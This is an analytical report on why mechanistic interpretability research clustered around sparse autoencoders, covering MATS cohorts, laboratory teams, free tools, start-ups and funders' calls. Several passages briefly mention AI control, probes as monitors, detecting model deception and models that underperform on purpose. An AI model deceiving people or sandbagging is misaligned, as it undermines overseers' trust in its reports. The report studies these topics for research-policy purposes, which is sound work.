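One of the main changes MATS planned after the winter was to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance". Under the heading "Fewer Mechanistic Interpretability Mentors" in its retrospective, MATS wrote that would-be scholars and mentors were still strongly interested in the subject, but that at 37% of talks it was "relatively over-represented". MATS wanted more work on evaluations, scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that are hard for people to check) and control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm).

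Rocket and colleagues don't mention SAEs in that section or argue that interpretability was failing. They explain the change more fully when describing how they choose mentors. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some of the work would still be useful if some agendas failed. This is an argument against a monoculture, however promising its main approach looks, because the field would have little to fall back on if that approach failed. The leaders also planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors.

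In the comments, a reader noticed that the next cohort still had many interpretability mentors and asked whether the change had taken effect. The programme replied with targets:

| Area | Winter 2023-24 | Target for Summer 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |
| Everything else | 21% | 21% |

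The effective number of approaches rises modestly, from 3.3 in the winter to 3.7, if everything else counts as one category. This change depends on how the topics are grouped. Kidd also reported that 8% of winter scholars worked on agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) and 3% on formal verification, and counting those two separately raises the winter figure to 3.7 as well.

MATS planned to train slightly more interpretability researchers in the summer than in the winter, although they would make up a smaller share of a larger programme. The summer cohort had about 90 scholars, 35% of whom would be about 32 people, compared with about 28 in the winter.

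The plan also did not address SAEs directly. Suppose the share of interpretability scholars working on SAEs matched the share of interpretability papers about them. Then about nine of the 28 interpretability scholars in the winter worked on SAEs, and about 20 of the 32 in the summer would have, if MATS hit its target. SAEs' share of the whole cohort would have risen from 15% to 23% even as interpretability's share fell. This estimate is rough, because some scholars wrote several papers and others none, but it shows how a programme that balances its portfolio by broad research area can become more concentrated on one technique without noticing.

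### Did applicants want this anyway?

MATS could reasonably reply that it was meeting existing demand. In its data on 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for the next two programmes, interpretability was the most popular area with both groups. The interest also predated the SAE boom. Scholars in the Winter 2022-23 cohort had organised their own study groups on mechanistic interpretability months before either of the first two big SAE papers came out.

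Akash, a commenter who works on AI policy, didn't think this settled the matter. He argued that scholars' interests are "a function of the program and its selection process", because MATS picks the mentors and the mentors attract applicants who like their kind of work. Akash pointed to ERA, another fellowship, which was giving two thirds of its places to governance and technical governance.

Akash seems right that MATS had a choice about how much interpretability to offer. With almost seven applicants for every place, it could probably have filled a cohort with a different mix of topics. But a shortage of mentors in at least one other area made that harder. Before Summer 2023, MATS approached seven people who worked on governance and strategy, and only one was interested. It later approached 25, and seven expressed interest.

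None of this evidence is specific to SAEs. Applicants said they wanted interpretability, and MATS's *AI Interpretability* described Nanda's work as reverse-engineering the algorithms that networks learn, which doesn't specify a technique. The papers are more informative because their topics differ by mentor. The three interpretability papers from the winter cohort that have Adrià Garriga-Alonso, another mentor, as an author are about circuits rather than SAEs. Nanda's two papers from the same months are on dictionary learning.

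That pattern would also appear if applicants had sorted themselves, with SAE enthusiasts applying to Nanda and circuit enthusiasts to Garriga-Alonso. Some sorting did happen. The paper on SAEs for board-game models is on the Summer 2024 list, but it was in the ICML workshop, whose submission deadline was 29 May, so the researchers were probably working on SAEs before the summer programme could influence them much.

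The change in Nanda's own papers is harder to explain by sorting. The paper from the Winter 2022-23 cohort trained small probes on neurons to find where a model represents particular concepts. A year later Nanda was supervising SAE projects, though he still recruited in the same way and for the same subject. Applicants' tastes may have changed in the meantime, but the obvious difference is that the SAE papers of autumn 2023 had come out and one of them was now on the reading list. Most likely, applicants had a general interest in mechanistic interpretability, and mentors directed much of that interest towards SAEs in response to the latest results from the laboratories.

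### Careers

At the end of the winter programme, over 60% of scholars saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, more than named any other obstacle. That concern favours projects that reliably end in a paper. SAE projects suited it because there were ready-made exercises, the small models were cheap to work on, and the ICML workshop called for SAE papers.

The laboratories were also an attraction. In a survey of 23 scholars, Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were the organisations they most wanted to see at a careers fair, and all three had SAE projects. Kidd attributed this preference to the scholars' research topics, since many worked on agendas whose leading teams were at those companies. Akash suspected that wanting to work at the companies also led people to choose the research done there. Both explanations are plausible, and the survey can't separate them. Nanda,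 who works at DeepMind and acknowledged being biased, thought the preference made sense for interpretability researchers, since few other places did the work.

Some scholars who worked on SAE projects went on to further work in the field. Joseph Bloom, one of the scholars on the paper about attention layers, now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, who wrote two of the summer's SAE papers, later helped build SAEBench with a third MATS alumnus, David Chanin. SAEBench compared over 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that those with better scores on the usual measures were not reliably more useful in practice. MATS had thus trained some of the people best placed to criticise the technique. But these are success stories, and MATS has not published outcomes for SAE scholars as a group, so it isn't possible to say whether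 they did better than those who chose other topics.

### Later cohorts

MATS has since added mentors faster than scholars, which makes any one mentor less important. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows (its newer word for scholars) and 57 mentors, and MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The average number of scholars per mentor has dropped from about three in Winter 2023-24 to just over one. MATS gives no breakdown by research area for either cohort, so it is unknown whether interpretability's share kept falling after the 35% target.

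Nanda's stream changed direction too. By February 2025, his list of suggested topics for applicants began with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. According to MATS's current description of the stream, *Neel Nanda*, it has had about 60 scholars and welcomes projects that use "whatever is the right tool for the job", including reading a model's chain of thought. The stream still trains people through an online course before admitting them, so a change in one mentor's views can lead new researchers to drop a technique as quickly as they took it up.

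## What did laboratories, start-ups and funders pay for?

Laboratories probably paid for most of the SAE work in 2024, through salaries and computing power. By April of that year, one of Anthropic's three main interpretability teams was working on SAEs, and both main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team concerned them. Charitable funders had supported some of the earliest SAE research and also paid for free tools that made the technique cheaper to use, but there is little sign that they steered the field towards SAEs. When Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, put out a call for proposals worth about $40 million in 2025, it asked for ways to go beyond SAEs.

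### Laboratory teams

In April 2024 Anthropic expected to keep expanding its interpretability team substantially that year and into 2025. If the team's 17 staff were split evenly between dictionary learning, attention and circuits, about six worked on dictionary learning. That figure may understate the team's effort on SAEs, because the team had also begun to trace circuits between SAE latents.

The team's bulletin for that month has seven items, besides a job notice and a review of other groups' papers, and four of them are about SAEs. In one, the team proposes a new training penalty, meant to find latents of which only a few at a time affect the model's output. The team had tried the penalty only briefly and didn't expect to return to it for some months, so it suggested that somebody else might like to work on it. In this way a laboratory can influence what outsiders work on without paying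 them.

As a partial hedge, Anthropic was setting up a small group to design models that would be easier to interpret. Tom Henighan, a member of the team, also wrote in the bulletin that the superposition hypothesis might well be wrong. He compared it to caloric theory, the old belief that heat is a substance that flows between objects, which was false but still led Sadi Carnot to the principles of the heat engine.

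Google DeepMind's team was more committed to SAEs. In its April 2024 update, the team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Six of the update's seven research notes were about SAEs, and the seventh described general software for inspecting models. For two of the six, the team tested recommendations from Anthropic. Anthropic's trick for reviving dead latents did worse than DeepMind's existing method until the team modified the trick. The team also tested a list of changes to SAE training and adopted only one of them.

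OpenAI's effort was less stable. Its SAE paper came from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024, a month before publishing the paper.

### How free tools changed the cost of a project

At the start of 2024, an outsider who wanted SAEs for a recent open model usually had to train them themselves. DeepMind reported that training a large SAE took about a day. At that speed, training one for each layer of a 26-layer model would take about 26 days, even if every setting was right the first time.

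Gemma Scope removed that cost for anyone willing to work on Gemma 2. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it on 31 July and also released Mishax, a tool used for much of the project's interpretability work.

Researchers who needed SAEs for a different model could train them with SAELens, a free software library. Decode Research maintains it on the code-sharing site GitHub, where about 1,000 people have bookmarked it and users have made 196 copies to modify.

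Neuronpedia, a free website, made the results easy to browse. It has a page, called a dashboard, for each latent. The dashboard shows the passages that activate the latent most, the words the latent makes the model more likely to produce, and how often the latent is active. Visitors can test the latent on new text or search for other latents by meaning. Since March 2024, Neuronpedia has also let other people's programs use its data. None of this requires installation or a graphics processor, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*.

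A student who wants to know how Gemma 2 represents French might fit a linear probe in an afternoon, including the time to collect labelled examples. Using an SAE used to require training one before the student could look for a French latent. With Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia, the student can type "French" into a search box. Probes took no more work than before, but they lost their main advantage for a first look at a model, which was speed. Methods that needed a large trained component nobody had released now looked like much more work by comparison.

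These tools probably brought more people to SAEs, though the evidence is circumstantial. They can't have started the trend. Gemma Scope came out two months after the deadline for the 2024 ICML workshop, when that summer's MATS scholars were already working on SAEs. It was early enough to help with some of the papers submitted to ICLR that autumn. Neuronpedia was available sooner, but its developers turned to SAEs only after other people had made them popular.

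### Neuronpedia's change of direction

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It used data and code from OpenAI and more data from Neel Nanda. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how it then became a computer game in which players explained what neurons respond to. The game collected over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

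Lin came to think that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, under the direction of Joseph Bloom, a former MATS scholar, Neuronpedia closed the game and began to support interpretability researchers more broadly, though in practice mostly those working on SAEs. Neuronpedia announced that its new purpose was to speed up SAE research and that it had funding for the next year from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work. Its page on Manifund, a donation site, was titled *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*. This is a clear case of a project moving from neurons to SAEs.

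Decode Research, the small organisation that now runs Neuronpedia and SAELens, is closer to a charity than a start-up. Its fiscal sponsor is a non-profit called Ashgro, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). Lin thanks the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and AISTOF for their contributions. The organisation's current work relies heavily on SAEs, although Neuronpedia, its best-known product, did not use them at first.

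Decode Research requested a grant for compute to make 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, each with an AI-written explanation. It had already made about a fifth of them. In the comments on the Manifund request, *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Nanda wrote that he had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Nanda worked at the laboratory that had trained these SAEs and also led the MATS stream in which most papers were about SAEs. None of this was hidden, and someone who thinks a technique is promising would naturally support it in several ways. But the laboratory release, the training stream and the grant were therefore not three independent judgements that SAEs deserved support.

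In a similar later grant, Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*, the donor asked a researcher to apply and then paid the full amount. The donor's reasons concerned infrastructure and people more than any SAE result. Decode Research had lost its team member with the strongest research background, and the donor wanted another researcher to replace that expertise.

Once the tools existed, researchers could also use them for other methods. By 2026 Neuronpedia had added a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models and a method for translating activations into text, though it was still adding SAEs.

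### Goodfire

Goodfire is the best-documented start-up connected with SAEs. It began in 2024, according to the page *Goodfire* by Lightspeed, one of its investors. Its founders were Eric Ho and Daniel Balsam, who had worked together at a recruiting start-up, and Tom McGrath, who had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

Goodfire announced its first $7 million in funding on 15 August 2024. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, describes a plan to sell tools that let developers see inside a model, find faults and edit its behaviour. The announcement mentions mechanistic interpretability but not SAEs. At least in public, investors were therefore backing a product and a team, and the company was free to change its method.

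Goodfire's first public research came out six weeks later and depended on SAEs, although its fundraising announcement had not. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) released a desktop program for examining and steering Meta's Llama 3 8B. They had trained an SAE on the model, and the program let users change the SAE's latents. Goodfire called SAEs the most successful tools of their kind so far.

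Only 3% of the $207 million that Goodfire raised in three rounds came from the seed round of August 2024. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in a round led by Menlo Ventures, less than a year after the company began. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* then reported another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Commercial money on this scale could help keep people in interpretability, but it arrived too late to explain why so many of them took up SAEs in the first half of 2024.

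### Grants to individual researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund funded SAE researchers much earlier. In the 11 months to March 2024 it paid out $5.4 million in 141 grants. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, report that the fund had been supporting Logan Smith for two years, at $40,000 every six months. It also supported Hoagy Cunningham, who worked with Smith on the September 2023 SAE paper. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent SAE researchers the fund had supported.

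Few of the fund's grants mention SAEs, however. The grant list in the Long-Term Future Fund's *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* has two, both from October 2023:

- $40,000 to Smith, for more work on finding features with SAEs
- $35,923 to Cunningham, to draft a paper on the "sparse coding project" and to support future research

The two SAE grants total $75,923, or 1.4% of what the fund paid out. The 30 entries on the list that mention SAEs, sparse coding or interpretability in some form total about $1.5 million, and the two grants make up 5% of that.

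The real share was probably higher. Aidan Ewart, another author of the September 2023 paper, received $7,929 for work described only as language-model interpretability. The fund's report lists one of Smith's stipends as funding for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but the results it highlights from Smith's work are on SAEs. An anonymous grantee also received $275,000 for an interpretability research platform. If that platform was for SAE work, this grant alone raises the share from 5% to 23%.

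The fund's money could also reach SAE research through MATS scholars. Rocket and colleagues report that 42 scholars applied to the fund after the winter of 2023-24 for money to continue their projects, and that it supported 30. Seven grants from March and April 2024 mention MATS in their descriptions, but none mentions SAEs. Their subjects include debate between AI systems, models that recognise their own writing and models that underperform on purpose. Only one, for research on circuits, is plainly about mechanistic interpretability. Another went to Ewart for work on a form of adversarial training.

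The remaining 23 grants are harder to trace because the list ends in April 2024, some grantees asked for anonymity, and some descriptions may not mention MATS. Between zero and 23 of the extension grants could therefore have paid for SAE projects, but zero seems unlikely because several of Nanda's scholars had such projects under way.

MATS also considered outside funding when deciding which of these scholars could stay for the extension, because it wanted an external opinion of their research. But the fund's opinion wasn't very independent, because the fund seems to have mostly accepted choices that mentors and MATS had already made. It approved 71% of the MATS applicants, compared with 24% of all the applications it considered seriously in the period covered by its report. MATS had already selected these scholars once, and it had designed one of their assignments around the fund's application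 form. One of the fund's grantmakers also ran a workshop for them on how the fund made decisions.

By the middle of 2024, however, the fund had raised its bar for mechanistic interpretability grants, partly to encourage safety research on other agendas. Zhang and colleagues explain that the subject was now "less neglected" by other funders and employers, thanks in part to recent advances by the fund's own grantees. They called this a mild or moderate change and were still optimistic about the research. The new bar applied to the whole subject, including work on circuits as well as SAEs, so it could reduce the amount of interpretability research without making it more varied.

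### Open Philanthropy's two calls

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, could spend far more than the Long-Term Future Fund. Its calls for proposals show what it wanted to fund before and after the SAE boom.

The earlier call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, dates from 2021 and closed in January 2022. It offered up to $1 million per project, over up to two years, in four areas, including interpretability. It doesn't mention SAEs or dictionary learning, but it suggested studying neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in scaling mechanistic interpretability to larger models. Researchers later used SAEs for both purposes, so the call may have increased demand for something like an SAE.

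The second call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), came in February 2025 and set aside roughly $40 million for 21 research areas, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Seven of the areas were grouped under model transparency, and one of those was finding the features that a model represents. In this area Open Philanthropy wanted to diversify beyond SAEs, which it called "currently the most widely studied approach".

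Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), described SAEs and their descendants as a "significant breakthrough" for identifying what a model represents, but it also listed several problems. SAEs made reconstruction errors that seemed important and persisted. Some latents were less specific to one concept than they first appeared, and others could be broken into smaller parts. Models might also represent some concepts with a more complicated structure than a single direction. Open Philanthropy thought that small improvements might fix these problems, but noted that many people were already working on them.

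Open Philanthropy required applicants to state which limitation of dictionary learning they wanted to address. They could still propose a thoughtful change to SAEs, but all else equal, Open Philanthropy preferred larger departures from existing techniques. It wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape". Its suggestions included looking for concepts that are active most of the time, which a sparsity penalty might miss, and taking apart a model's weights instead of its activations.

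This was a clear attempt to support other approaches, but it kept dictionary learning as the standard of comparison. Researchers with an unrelated method for finding features still had to present it as addressing a weakness of SAEs and, where appropriate, test it on SAEBench, a set of SAE tests that MATS alumni had helped build. These requirements would have been easier to meet for researchers already familiar with SAEs from their work in 2024 than for those who had spent the year on something else.

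The other transparency areas were more open to work on SAEs. Open Philanthropy was especially keen to fund practical uses of interpretability. Researchers could use SAEs or any other technique, provided that they compared it with the best methods that don't look inside the model. A separate area covered probes for catching bad behaviour as it happens, and one of its suggested projects was to train probes on SAE latents. The funder was therefore still willing to support work that used SAEs, but it declined to pay for many more small improvements to them.

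Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list favoured subjects its own evaluators knew well. Few evaluators would have understood an approach that few people had worked on, and any funder that wants variety has this problem when it relies on the existing field for advice.

### Did funders cause the clustering?

The dates and amounts of funding make it hard to believe that funders caused the concentration on SAEs. They would have had to provide money before researchers chose SAEs, favour SAEs over other approaches, and spend enough to change many researchers' minds.

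| Date | Funder | What the money was for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call closed January 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Interpretability in general, with no mention of SAEs |
| October 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | Two SAE grants, $75,923 in total |
| Early 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | A year of Neuronpedia |
| August 2024 | Lightspeed and other investors | $7 million for Goodfire |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million for 21 areas, including alternatives to SAEs |

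Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was a response to the surge in SAE research. It can't have caused the surge, which had peaked or at least become obvious the year before. The 2021 call came early enough to have caused it, but wasn't about SAEs. Only the Long-Term Future Fund made grants that were both early and specific to SAEs, and they were small.

The fund's SAE grants were small compared with the cost of a company research team. If each of the roughly six people on Anthropic's dictionary-learning team cost $300,000 a year, which is probably too low for a leading AI company, the team would have cost $1.8 million a year before computing. That is more than 20 times the total of the fund's two named SAE grants. Even with the anonymous $275,000 included, the fund's grants would come to about a fifth of the team's annual cost.

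Zhang thought that the SAE work by Anthropic and by independent researchers was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety and interpretability in 2023. If the independent paper persuaded many people that SAEs worked, the fund's well-timed support had a large effect for very little money. But a senior figure in AI safety, whom Zhang doesn't name, read a draft of the report and strongly disagreed, arguing that only Anthropic's paper had enough evidence to justify other researchers building on it. Zhang found this plausible but not fully convincing. The two papers came out about a month apart, so it's difficult to separate their effects. If the critic was right, the fund mainly helped to train people whom Anthropic later hired, and the field would have turned to SAEs anyway.

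Funders more plausibly contributed to the concentration on SAEs indirectly, by paying for programmes without asking which techniques they taught. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $709,567 for an extension of MATS, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2026). When a grant funds a whole programme, the mentors' choices determine which research it supports. If most of a cohort's interpretability papers are about SAEs, a funder with no stated view on SAEs is still paying for a lot of SAE research. Funders could have set conditions, or asked MATS how many of its scholars worked on each technique.

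Researchers may also have chosen SAEs because they expected funders to favor them, which is hard to rule out because applicants rarely explain their choice of topic in public. But by mid-2024 one of the main funders of independent researchers had announced that it would be stricter about funding mechanistic interpretability, which made grants a weaker reason to choose SAEs. Jobs were a more plausible attraction, since Anthropic was hiring and had publicly described what its teams worked on.

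### From better SAEs to tests of usefulness

By 2026 at least one large funder had stopped organising its interpretability funding around methods. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, requested proposals, due 26 May, on detecting and reducing deception by language models. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, and more funding might follow if the pilot made real progress.

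Schmidt Sciences defined deceptive behaviour broadly, as cases where what a model says or does contradicts what it internally represents as true or best. Researchers could use probes, SAEs, changes to a model's weights or anything else that might detect or reduce such behaviour. Their methods had to outperform those that don't need access to the model's weights. Schmidt Sciences also wanted negative results showing where ordinary training consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

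One example Schmidt Sciences gave of research it would not fund was work on SAE training objectives that doesn't measure the effect on monitoring or steering. That would exclude a paper whose only result is a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, a common kind of SAE paper in 2024. Work on the same SAE would be eligible if it showed that the SAE helped to catch a model lying. The SAE would face strong competition from supervised probing, which Schmidt Sciences considered the best method then available for detecting deceptive behaviour.

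## Which other approaches got less attention, and were they crowded out?

The available evidence doesn't show that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) crowded out any of the seven main alternatives. Crowding out is plausible for three of them: linear probes, the reverse-engineering of small models, and methods that take apart a network's weights instead of its activations. For steering, causal abstraction, developmental interpretability and architectures designed to be interpretable, there is no evidence of a loss, though one may have occurred. Weight-based methods are the most interesting case because the people who developed them had spent much of 2024 on SAEs.

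### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out means that one approach's growth causes another to get fewer people or less money than it would otherwise have had. A falling share of researchers is not enough to show this. If 10 of a field's 50 researchers work on circuits, and the field doubles to 100 while the same 10 people work on circuits, their share falls from 20% to 10% without anyone leaving. But a steady headcount doesn't rule out crowding out, because 15 people might have worked on circuits if SAEs hadn't existed.

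Whether SAEs crowded out other approaches depends on what SAE researchers would have done instead. If, for example, 30 people took up SAEs and ten of them would otherwise have worked on other kinds of mechanistic interpretability, those approaches lost ten people. If the other 20 would have been outside the field, SAEs also brought in newcomers who might later move to another approach.

Some resources were fixed in the short run. Neel Nanda's ten places in the MATS training programme would have existed without SAEs, and most would presumably have gone to other interpretability projects. Goodfire's first $7 million was probably not diverted from other approaches. Two of the company's founders came from a recruiting start-up, and its venture investors were unlikely to have funded academic work on causal abstraction instead.

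The MATS publication lists allow a rough estimate of any crowding out. Between the winter of 2023-24 and the summer of 2024, SAE papers rose from three to 11, while interpretability papers on other methods stayed at six. But the summer cohort was larger. If the winter's mix of topics had continued, about 11 of the summer's 17 interpretability papers would have been on other methods, five more than there were.

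That assumes scholars would have written as many papers without SAEs, but SAEs were a fairly dependable way to finish a project in ten weeks. If papers on other methods had instead grown in proportion to the planned number of interpretability scholars, there would have been about seven, one more than the actual number. The loss was probably between one and five papers, though it isn't possible to tell from the lists which methods they would have covered.

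Other approaches may also have lost funding indirectly. In mid-2024, the Long-Term Future Fund became more selective about mechanistic interpretability grants because of advances that came partly from SAE researchers. The success of SAEs may therefore have made it harder to get a grant to study circuits, though it's unknown how many applicants this affected.

### Probes used as monitors

A linear probe can serve as a monitor if it runs on a model's activations while people use the model and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Because bad behaviour is rare, even an accurate probe can raise many false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a probe that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Developers can still use such a probe as a first filter that takes little compute, and send whatever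 it flags to a slower, more accurate check.

Training probes takes so little computing power that a shortage of it could hardly have held back the research, but a shortage of researchers could have. Nanda's MATS scholars trained probes on neurons in the winter of 2022-23, and a year later his stream was mostly producing SAE papers. The stream had limited places, so it is plausible that SAE work crowded out work on probes, though the evidence comes from a single stream and the earlier project was basic research rather than monitoring.

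If SAEs did crowd out probing, the effect didn't last. Probes have since outperformed SAEs on several practical tasks, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals had a separate area for probing, and by 2026 Schmidt Sciences considered supervised probing the best way to detect deceptive behaviour.

### Steering vectors and representation engineering

Steering vectors are almost as simple as probes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a hypothetical AI with three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the subject is cats. If they average (0.1, 0, 0.35) on other subjects, the difference, (0.7, 0, 0), is a rough direction for cats. Comparing new activations with that direction gives a simple probe, and adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes should push the text towards cats.

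Representation engineering is a broader programme built on the same idea. Its researchers study patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. Dan Hendrycks, one of its originators, argues that a model's individual parts reveal less than their organisation does, because models often keep most of their behaviour when whole layers are removed. According to the quotations in *SAE vs. RepE*, Hendrycks and colleagues have since used the approach to make models unlearn concepts with dangerous uses, be more honest and resist adversarial attacks.

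The claim that SAEs crowded out steering is unsupported. The widely cited MATS project on refusal, which steered models with a single direction, came from Nanda's stream at the height of its work on SAEs. SAE researchers also did a good deal of steering, using latents instead of averaged directions.

### Causal abstraction

In causal abstraction, a researcher guesses what algorithm a model uses and tests the guess by intervening on the model. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the researcher suspects that it starts by adding the first two. The researcher runs the model on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then takes the part of the activation thought to hold 4 + 5 and copies it over the part thought to hold 1 + 2. If the guess is right, the model should now answer 9 + 3 = 12 on the first problem.

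Distributed alignment search is a way to find which part of the activation to copy. It learns a rotation R of the activation space, so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the predicted effect on as many pairs of inputs as possible:

h = Rᵀ[(I − P)Rh₁ + PRh₂]

Here h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs, P keeps only the chosen coordinates, and h is the patched activation. As with a probe, someone has to think of the variable in advance. But the swap succeeds only if it changes the model's answer, whereas a probe can succeed on information the model never uses.

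Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed both ideas, mainly at Stanford. University groups like this one had their own staff and students, so they didn't directly lose people when Anthropic or a MATS stream changed topic. SAEs may still have attracted students who would otherwise have worked on causal abstraction, but there is no evidence of this yet, so the claim of crowding out is unsupported.

### Developmental interpretability

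Developmental interpretability studies how a network's structure forms during training, instead of analyzing the finished network. It draws on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with how tightly data constrain a model's weights. One measure of this is how fast the region of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller.

In a model with two weights, a and b, and a loss of a² + b², the weights with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε. If the loss is only a², b can take any value, and the low-loss region with b between −1 and 1 has area 4√ε, which shrinks more slowly as ε approaches 0. The exponent of ε, called the learning coefficient, is 1 for the disc and 1/2 when b is free. A change in the coefficient during training can be a sign that the network has acquired a new structure.

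Timaeus, a non-profit founded in 2023, was pursuing an approach based on singular learning theory in 2024 with mathematicians at the University of Melbourne. Mathematicians drawn to the theory probably weren't choosing between it and training SAEs, so SAEs were less likely to crowd out this work than work on probes or circuits. This is an inference without supporting evidence.

### Architectures designed to be interpretable

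Another option is to build networks that are easier to understand. Anthropic had tried this with SoLU, a replacement for the usual function that turns a neuron's input into its output. It had also spent years trying to remove layer normalisation, a rescaling step that makes it harder to see how one part of a network affects another.

In April 2024 Anthropic announced an experimental working group on interpretable architectures. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn wrote that SoLU hadn't been the right approach to its particular problem, but that work on architecture now might save a lot of interpretability effort later. The group belonged to both the interpretability team and the team that trains Anthropic's models. It would be smaller "for now" than the teams working on dictionary learning, attention and circuits, and some of its members also worked on other projects.

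Anthropic set up its architectures group in the middle of its SAE work, so its effort on architectures was growing. The group's size therefore isn't evidence that SAEs crowded this work out.

Researchers elsewhere were also working on architectures. One paper in the autumn 2024 conference sample was about bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of their input, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). Researchers can therefore analyse these layers directly from their weights. The claim that SAEs crowded out this kind of work is unsupported.

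### Reverse-engineering small models

Some researchers have tried to explain small models completely. In a well-known example from 2023, Nanda and others worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The network converts each number into angles and combines them with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which turns addition into rotation around a circle. Researchers can check such an explanation thoroughly, but it's unclear how much they can learn from it about a model that does thousands of different things.

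Related work on circuits had researchers and funding in 2024. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's MATS scholars wrote three papers on circuits that winter, and Anthropic had a circuits team. Of the 89 papers in the autumn sample, 13 had circuits or heads in their titles, compared with 18 for SAEs.

Some influential researchers preferred SAEs to this kind of work, however. *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024) discusses a study of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to work out who receives something in a sentence. Lee Sharkey called the study a very solid contribution but thought it took the wrong approach, because it started with a task that people had chosen. He wanted to map a network's components first and form hypotheses afterwards, as geneticists do with large datasets. Meanwhile, Anthropic's circuit researchers had begun tracing circuits between SAE latents.

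SAEs therefore plausibly drew people away from explaining small models piece by piece. But much of that shift may have been a change of tools, since a researcher who traces a circuit between SAE latents is still studying circuits.

### Sharkey's SAE agenda

Sharkey, a co-founder of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was among the first to propose SAEs as a solution to superposition, in 2022. He admitted that he brought them up so often that it had become "a point of personal embarrassment". *Sparsify* set out his plans for the next two years or more. He wanted to improve SAEs, then use them to "decompile" a network, rewriting it to compute with interpretable latents instead of neurons. In later stages, he planned to group the latents into larger units, describe them automatically, and use the results to evaluate whether models were safe.

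Sharkey also had doubts, because he saw no formal reason to expect that sparsity would lead to short descriptions in human terms. He supported work that might find a better criterion or method, and he warned the community not to get stuck in a local optimum (a solution that beats its close neighbours but not more distant ones).

One commenter offered to bet that mild tweaks to SAEs would not produce short, understandable explanations that recovered over 75% of the training compute of a model's components. Sharkey replied that he wasn't fully convinced by SAEs either, but thought they were the best method available for ambitious work.

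His team changed course within ten months. In mid-2024, having just finished several interpretability projects, Apollo Research listed more than 45 ideas for what to do next. That August, Sharkey posted two pieces of work that questioned the usual interpretation of SAEs. One showed that a second SAE could break the first one's latents into smaller parts. In January 2025, the team published its first method for decomposing weights.

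Sharkey later explained the change in a podcast interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025). He had noticed conceptual and practical problems with SAEs, while his colleague Lucius Bushnaq had been thinking about what would be a sound basis for decomposing networks. The new method combined the two lines of thought.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the review by Sharkey and colleagues, came out four days after Sharkey's team announced the method. The team referred readers to the review for a fuller account of the problems with SAEs. The review's authors include Geiger, who works on causal abstraction, as well as Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, the laboratories that had invested most in SAEs.

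### Why studying one layer's activations may mislead

That same month, two members of the Apollo team made the general argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which are patterns that help describe the numbers at one layer, from features of the model, which are the variables that its later computations use. An ordinary SAE is trained only on one layer's activations, so nothing in its training favors the variables that the model uses.

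Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. The model's own features are then two colours and two shapes. An SAE that learns those four features needs two active latents for each object, one for colour and one for shape, while an SAE that learns a latent for each combination, such as "red square", needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the combined latents, even though the model doesn't use them.

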